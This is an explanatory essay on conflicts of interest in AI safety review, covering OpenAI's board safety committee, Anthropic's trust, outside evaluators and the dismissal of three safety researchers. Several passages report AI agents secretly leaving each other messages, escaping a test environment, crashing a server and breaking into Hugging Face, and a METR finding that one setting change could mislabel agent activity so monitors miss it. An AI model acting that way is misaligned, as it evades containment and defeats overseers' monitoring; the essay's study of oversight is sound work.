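# Conflicts of interest in AI safety review: panels, internal audit teams and outside evaluators

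## What makes a safety reviewer independent

A reviewer of AI safety has a conflict of interest when they have a reason, apart from the evidence, to prefer one answer about whether a system is safe enough. Developers, the companies that train and release the most advanced models, test them for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a result passes a limit. Someone still has to judge whether the tests were good and whether the results permit a release. The reviewers who see most of the evidence usually are employed by the developer, work under contract to it, or need its permission to examine the model. Accountants, bank supervisors and medical researchers faced the same problem long ago, and most of the vocabulary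 for discussing it comes from their fields.

### The reviewers and a release decision

Safety staff do the initial work of running tests, building safeguards and writing up the results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows the other internal roles from listed companies and other established industries. A senior manager owns each risk and decides how to handle it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager, because managers left to themselves tend to give in to deadlines, but does not make the risk decisions. The board of directors oversees senior management, usually through an audit or risk committee. An internal audit team checks the company's controls and reports to that committee, not to the managers whose work it checks.

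An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its practices. METR, for example, is a research group that measures what AI models can do on their own. An external auditor is a firm that checks a company's claims and controls against set criteria and gives an opinion, as a financial auditor does with the accounts. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to have such an audit every year from 2028.

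Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software and hopes to release it in a month. The safety staff find that it can break into most of their practice networks, so they build a filter to block suspicious requests. The manager responsible for cyber risk proposes releasing the model with the filter on, and the chief risk officer asks how the filter would hold up against a patient attacker. An outside evaluator, given two weeks of access over the internet, gets past the filter on the ninth day. The manager replies that a fix is ready, and the board's safety committee must either delay the release or trust a fix that no outsider has tested. Some months later, internal audit checks whether the staff ran every test that the safety framework promised and whether the right person signed off. The external auditor makes similar checks once a year, and outsiders may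 be able to read the findings.

Anyone in this case could reach a softer conclusion than the evidence supports. The safety staff built the filter, the manager has a launch date to meet, the evaluator wants access to the next model too, and the committee members may owe their seats to the chief executive.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts reviewers by their distance from the developer instead of by job. Some work inside the company, some are outsiders whom the company selects or pays, and some are neither selected nor paid by it, such as government bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. An evaluator under contract to the developer belongs in the second group, however good its reputation. Internal audit belongs in the first, whatever its reporting line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit's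 partial independence from the product teams is not enough on its own to give outsiders credible assurance.

### Conflict of interest, and why honesty does not cure it

A careful definition of conflict of interest comes from medicine. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* separates a professional's primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or sound research, from secondary interests such as money, promotion or favours to friends. A conflict exists when a secondary interest might unduly influence the professional's judgement about the primary one. For a safety reviewer, the primary interest is a correct answer about the danger. The secondary interests, such as a salary, shares, a renewed contract or the good opinion of colleagues, are mostly respectable in themselves.

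A conflict of interest exists when a reviewer's circumstances might sway their judgment, whether or not they do, so pointing one out is a judgment about the situation, not the person. A reviewer who protests that money would never influence them may be right and still have a conflict. The committee does not judge motives because nobody can reliably establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People affected by a decision often cannot assess it, and those who can may manage to only after the damage is done. This weakens the argument, made by some professionals, that people should judge the decision itself. The argument is weaker still in AI, where much of the evidence behind a release stays confidential.

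Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee judges how likely undue influence is from the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the reviewer's discretion. It judges the possible harm from what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account. A safety reviewer with shares in a developer has a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria. The shares may be worth far more than a year's pay, the tests leave wide discretion, the model may reach millions of users, and few people can check the reviewer's work.

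Conflicts of interest can bias even honest reviewers. The committee points to social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions and that the recipient may not notice. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA (2025), warns accountants about unconscious bias, including confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs. Such biases can affect safety testing because the tester has to decide how many attempts the model gets, how much help to give it, whether a half-finished break-in counts and when to stop looking. A tester who hopes for good news can make a defensible choice each time, always favoring a reassuring result, and produce a report that contains no false statements. Appealing to the tester's integrity would not help, since the tester already believes the report. Experimenters have measured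 a bias of this kind in auditors.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, when they can reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. They are independent in appearance if the known facts would not lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the reviewer's integrity or objectivity had suffered. This third party need not be an accountant, but has the knowledge to weigh every relevant fact that the accountant knows or could reasonably know. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a leaflet from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), says that independence of mind "is not enough" and that an impartial observer must be able to see it.

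The National Academies committee distrusts talk of "appearances" because it thinks rules about merely perceived conflicts suggest that these matter less than "actual" ones, and let badly informed people cast suspicion on proper conduct. The accountants' test avoids most of the second problem because its observer knows the facts. The test is harder to apply to AI, where Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An outsider who doesn't know whether the evaluator needed the developer's consent to publish can't apply the test.

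### Five threats

IESBA sorts the dangers to a reviewer's judgement into five categories, which carry over to AI with little change:

- *Self-interest*: a financial or other interest influences the reviewer. An evaluator owns shares in the developer whose new model they are testing.
- *Self-review*: the reviewer relies on earlier work of their own, or of a colleague, without assessing it properly. The engineer who built a developer's monitoring system sits on the panel that decides whether it works.
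- *Advocacy*: the reviewer promotes the company's position until objectivity suffers. A director who has assured lawmakers that the company's models are safe votes on whether the next one is.
- *Familiarity*: a long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic or too accepting. An evaluator with two years at a desk in the developer's office takes an engineer's word for something that a newcomer would have tested.
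- *Intimidation*: real or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively. A safety researcher drops a doubt from a report after a manager remarks that the launch date will not move.

One circumstance can create several threats to independence. A former employee who helped train a model, kept shares in the company and now reviews the model's successor poses at least self-interest and familiarity threats. If the old work is part of the new system, there is also a self-review threat. Such reviewers are not rare. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it.

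Accountants who find a threat to their independence above an acceptable level must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work. The usual tools for handling conflicts of interest follow the same logic. An exclusion rule keeps people with a named tie or role out of a review. Recusal is milder, since a panel member with a tie sits out one decision but stays on the panel. A cooling-off period makes people wait a set time before they move between a company and its reviewer. Disclosure leaves the tie in place but lets others take it into account.

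### Six questions for any reviewer

Others cannot observe how threats to independence affect a reviewer's judgment, but they can, at least in principle, examine the arrangements the reviewer works under. Six questions cover these arrangements: who appoints the reviewer, who pays them, who can remove them, what they may see, who must act on their findings, and who may publish those findings.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. They argue that this is true both when a developer commissions an evaluation and when it merely agrees to one.

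The company under review often both chooses and pays its reviewer, as companies do with their financial auditors. This client-pays model lets a developer look for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the result, but say this is not enough, because a reviewer may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding.

Removal takes several forms. An employer can dismiss a safety researcher. A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, or not invite the evaluator back for the next model, which does not look like a decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists exit clauses among the ways to reassure nervous developers. These clauses would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. A reviewer who agreed to one would give the developer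 a way to block unfavorable findings.

Reviewers' access can cover more than the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into systems, staff and documents, and argue for all three, so that reviewers can check a written procedure against what the engineers say and what the software does. There may be nobody required to act on the findings, or the duty may fall to a named senior employee, the board or a government body. Publication can range from nothing to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the reviewer would tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

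Independence in one respect does not make up for a lack of it in another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in 2025 by several countries' AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the paper reports that teams that designed a test but did not control the computers, funds or model access behind it had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. Whatever the definition, an evaluator that is free to publish may still depend on computing credits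 that a provider can withdraw.

### Access against independence

Most disputes over who should review AI arise because insiders know more but outsiders are freer to speak. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements rest on deep access but lack credibility because the company has an interest in them. They add that third parties may have no such interest but often lack the access they need to assess the risk.

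A March 2026 pilot suggests that inside access helps reviewers find flaws. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Changing a single setting could put the wrong label on an agent's activity, and the monitors would then probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Most outside evaluators test a model through an online interface and could not have found it.

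Charnock and colleagues favour putting reviewers inside developers, but concede that evaluators who hope for future work or grow friendly with the staff have reasons to soften their findings. Rotating reviewers would help, but each new one has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Colleagues who stay outside the developer could also check the findings from time to time. The three-week March pilot supports the case for access, but it was too short to show whether a reviewer who stays for years would go on reporting flaws as readily.

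The people best able to judge an advanced model have often worked for a company that builds one. Charnock and colleagues think a ban on everyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable because so few people are qualified. Stein and colleagues describe the same trade-off as one between independence and efficiency, and examined how nine high-risk fields, mainly in the United States, handle it. Government bodies were more involved in audits where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should carry out the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI themselves. Their study compares who audits whom but does not measure whether the audits worked.

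How much independence a reviewer gives up for access depends partly on whether the developer can refuse that access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. By contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps examiners permanently inside the largest American banks, and they do not need the banks' permission. Those examiners can still grow fond of the people they supervise or start to see them as future employers, so federal law makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

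## Board safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike outside evaluators, directors do not have to negotiate for access. They can call for documents, question engineers and tell the chief executive to wait, so a safety committee of directors could have both an insider's knowledge and the power to stop a release. But it may lack distance from the company, since directors also answer for its growth. The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 calls for independent board committees. OpenAI has had one since 2024, and it is the source of most of the public evidence about how such committees work.

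### Panels that could only advise

Companies had tried weaker panels before. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of Google's AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

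Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice to keep face recognition off its cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The board's advice had worked when the company was inclined to agree, but otherwise members could do little except leave and say why.

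### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its members were four directors (the chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Less than ten days before the announcement, as Fortune (2024) noted, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

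Accountants would call this a clear self-review threat. Several of the employees ran the teams whose work the committee was evaluating, and their boss was also a member. The arrangement made some sense for a group that only gave advice, because nobody outside the company knew its systems as well, but much less for one that might have to overrule the chief executive.

OpenAI changed the membership when the 90 days were up. That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" of four directors and no employees. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman left, as *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported. The committee gained authority to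 delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee held that authority "along with the full board", however, which still included Altman. Its information came mainly from the people it oversaw. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it would talk regularly with the safety and security teams. When OpenAI appointed Kolter as a director in 2024, he also had roles at Bosch, the engineering company, and Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. A start-up in that field has an interest in good relations with AI developers, though nothing suggests that this interest affected Kolter's decisions.

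### The conditions of 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit and can raise capital more easily. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed conditionally not to oppose the change.

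Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Without the power to override those thresholds, the committee could only enforce limits that management had written. The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) closely match these.

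The chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board meetings as an observer and must receive whatever its directors receive. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI cannot drop these terms as easily as Google dropped its council. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority. The committee's members have less protection, because neither set of conditions gives them fixed terms or stops the rest of the Foundation's board from replacing a member who causes trouble.

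The approval right is also hard for outsiders to judge, because it depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring and includes staff of the AI policy group Encode, makes this point in its September update. OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the company must bring to the committee.

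### The same people on both boards

Critics object most often to the overlap between the committee and the board of the company it oversees. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter would also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman therefore sat on both the committee and the company's board, so they could stop a release but also shared responsibility for the revenue it would bring.

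OpenAI's reason for having directors sit on both boards was "to avoid fragmented governance", which has some merit. A separate board might hear of plans late, know the business poorly and fight the company over matters that a joint board would settle early. OpenAI also has a legal answer to the objection, since the rule about considering only the mission applies to directors of both boards. Directors who sit on both must take yearly training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

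A rule about what directors may consider does not remove their reason to prefer one answer. Under the National Academies' definition, a conflict depends on the director's circumstances, which the rule does not change. A director who approved a revenue target last month has to set it aside when a safety question comes up, and nobody can check whether they did. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

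Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's matters most for safety review because he sits on the committee. He runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, so he depends commercially on a supplier whose products he can delay. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The coalition has an interest in making the list long, and the list includes an investment in a data-centre fund alongside direct customers.

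A director who stays off the company's board can still have a conflict of interest. The Foundation held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, along with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Kolter does not personally profit from these holdings, but he helps run a charity that will have far more to give away if the company does well. A long delay to an important model could cost the charity billions.

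### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, also quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff, but said the commitments might not be put into practice.

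Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony contradicts the claim that the committee never does anything. It does not show how hard the cases were, because Kolter did not say which models were involved or how long they were delayed. A company might readily accept a two-week delay but resist a six-month one.

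In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff noticed that agents working in separate environments were leaving each other messages. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the board's safety committee heard about any of this before the break-in, although OpenAI has since said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

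The power to halt a release could not have prevented the incident, because the harm came from tests on an unreleased model. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models, but to intervene at that stage, members would have needed to learn about a series of small technical oddities within weeks. They are part-time directors who rely on others to inform them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support the committee. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety".

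If the committee has no staff, the company may not be solely responsible. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. The committee could ask for its own engineers, but they would still be the company's employees unless the Foundation hired them itself.

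California sued OpenAI in November 2026, a year after Attorney General Rob Bonta had accepted the committee's powers as a condition. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Bonta counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Paul Christiano's appointment

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (9 September 2026) incorrectly reported that he was joining the company's board as well. The committee had four members in November 2025. If all four have stayed, it now has five, three of whom are also directors of the company.

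Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped to develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, includes evaluating advanced models. He is unusually well qualified, but overseeing former colleagues creates a familiarity threat, and overseeing a technique he helped to create may create a self-review threat. The Foundation's announcement does not mention whether he still owns any OpenAI equity.

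According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government post. This protects the government's testing from his tie to OpenAI, but it does not excuse him from any of the committee's decisions. The announcement lists no recusals by other members.

Christiano's own account suggests he was not a friendly appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

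The appointment also met OpenAI's late October 2026 deadline for having a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year, concedes that Christiano satisfies the requirement but points out that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had originally planned for an existing director to give up a company seat. It added a new director instead, so the other nine still serve on both boards.

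### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to deal with the same conflict one level up, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main power is to elect directors. The trust does not review models or approve releases. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special class of stock would let them elect a growing share of the board, and eventually most of it.

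Anthropic's trustees are less exposed to conflicts of interest than OpenAI's committee members, because they do not sit on the company's board and the chief executive does not choose them. Two of the first five trustees left when their other work clashed with the role. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, stepped down in 2023 to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

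Because of this distance, an Anthropic trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous cannot stop its release. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule management. That takes time, and a release decision may take only days. The ban on trustees holding stock does not apply to directors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is both a director and a large shareholder.

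Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing shows the limits on the trust's power. According to Fortune's report on the company's dual-class share structure, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They lose that control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

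The trust's power has no end date, but the 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is a fair worry about a body that picks its own members. It also means the trustees cannot be sure of keeping their power in a serious dispute with the shareholders. The word "directly" matters too, because a trustee might still have an interest in Anthropic through a fund or an employer.

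### Who decides on a release

Management makes the first decision at both companies. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A release can therefore go ahead without a committee vote, unless the unpublished contract requires one.

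OpenAI has tightened its practice since the Hugging Face incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the wording on oversight is loose, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. OpenAI did not say who had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

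Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. They had to share a decision to deploy and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they needed neither body's approval. Changes to the policy itself needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. Anthropic published a third version in February 2026, so this division of duties may have changed.

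In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Independent oversight falls under the governance criteria, so a low total does not by itself mean weak oversight. The scores are also based on what companies have written down, so a committee that exists only on paper could score as well as one that works.

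OpenAI's written commitments have since become less clear. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version. The new document largely covers models released outside the company and does not assign the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, whereas the older framework commits the company to working with them. OpenAI faces penalties under California law only for breaking its commitments in the newer document. By September 2026 it still had not updated the older one to reflect the committee's place in the Foundation or the committee's power to halt releases, though it had promised a revision in August.

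### The six questions at both companies

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman | The trustees choose their successors and elect most of the company's directors |
| Who pays them? | The company must supply the Foundation's staff and resources; members' own pay is not part of the 2025 conditions | Trustees may not directly hold company stock |
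| Who can remove them? | The Foundation's board; members have no fixed term | Terms of one year in the 2023 design; the trust's powers are open to amendment |
| What may they see? | Management's briefings; the chair receives everything the company's board receives | Under the 2025 policy, each decision to deploy and the reports behind it |
| Who must act on their findings? | The company, which needs the committee's approval on safety and security | Nobody directly; the trust can change the directors |
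| Who may publish? | The committee treats its proceedings as confidential | The 2023 design contains no duty to publish |

OpenAI's committee has more power over a particular release than Anthropic's trustees do, but the trustees have fewer reasons to want the release to go ahead. The public gets no regular account of what the reviewers found at either company. It knows about the OpenAI committee's two formal requests for delay because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and the campaigners want it to cover when the committee used its authority and how it learned of the summer's incidents. OpenAI's staff also appeal to the committee. The three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to it, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni,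 reminded its members that they were responsible for overseeing safety.

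## Safety staff and internal audit inside an AI company

The three researchers who wrote that letter had reviewed OpenAI's models from inside the company. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Mikita Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers never intended. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI dismissed all three at the start of October 2026 and says they mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs.

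### The leak inquiry

Since late 2024 OpenAI's reasoning models have written out their working step by step before answering, and safety staff read these notes for signs of trouble. In the summer of 2026 people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, is the fullest account of what followed. At OpenAI, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed after OpenAI had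 authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He told colleagues he feared METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

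On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI had opened a leak investigation. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called each of them to a separate meeting at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

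### Two accounts

OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings on 9 October in a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026). They wrote that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for work, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

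Korbak says the one reason OpenAI gave him, orally, was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. They say IT did not, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the problem was.

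The two accounts agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that its officers checked personal phones, that some of the chats were deleted automatically, and that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. They disagree about whether anyone passed on company secrets. All three researchers deny it, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it.

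The timing looks bad for OpenAI. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that its president had signed an accord on outside auditing two days before the dismissals. But all three researchers had voiced alarm in public while they worked there, which weakens the theory that OpenAI simply punished criticism. The newsletter thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI may have tolerated public complaints but disliked how closely its staff worked with auditors. Its investigators may also have blundered. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni admits that part of him hopes the cause was a bad investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep".

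OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring outside auditors into the company, keep models' reasoning readable and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. Twenty House Democrats were not satisfied, and on 29 October they sent Altman 11 sets of questions about what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside groups to work inside the company for limited periods. The dismissed researchers called the terms a retreat from what Altman had promised in September.

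### When the company can dismiss its reviewer

If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced a rule that every developer needs. Rivals or hostile governments could use leaked model designs, and no sensible independence rules would protect the job of a reviewer who leaked them. If the researchers are right, the company removed reviewers for working too closely with auditors. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Its safety staff therefore fail the accountants' test of independence in appearance, even if every step of the inquiry was proper.

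Staff who remain are not much better placed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since researchers who do not know which message led to the three dismissals can protect themselves only by sending fewer. OpenAI has reasons for its silence, because employers usually keep such matters private and may face legal limits on what they disclose. But it could still have shown its evidence to someone whom management does not control. The board's Safety and Security Committee had the researchers' letter, but the research leaders gave the public answer. A one-sentence statement from the committee that it had read the file and found the decision justified would have been more credible and disclosed nothing private.

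Clearer rules about what employees can tell outside evaluators would also help. Anthropic told its employees in October that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures, where it saw a high risk of leaks. An Anthropic researcher therefore knows which subjects to avoid. OpenAI's November agreements instead restrict which employees assessors can talk to freely. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from the safety group Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo has also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says assessors can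 ask to speak to other employees, but someone who wants to report their own manager's shortcut would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

### Pay, promotion, colleagues and stock

Most pressure on an employed reviewer falls short of dismissal. The company sets their salary and bonus, decides their next job and controls their team's budget. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models, to work on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Candela said he chose to move, so his case is not evidence of pressure, but a company could replace a reviewer with a more pliable one just as quietly.

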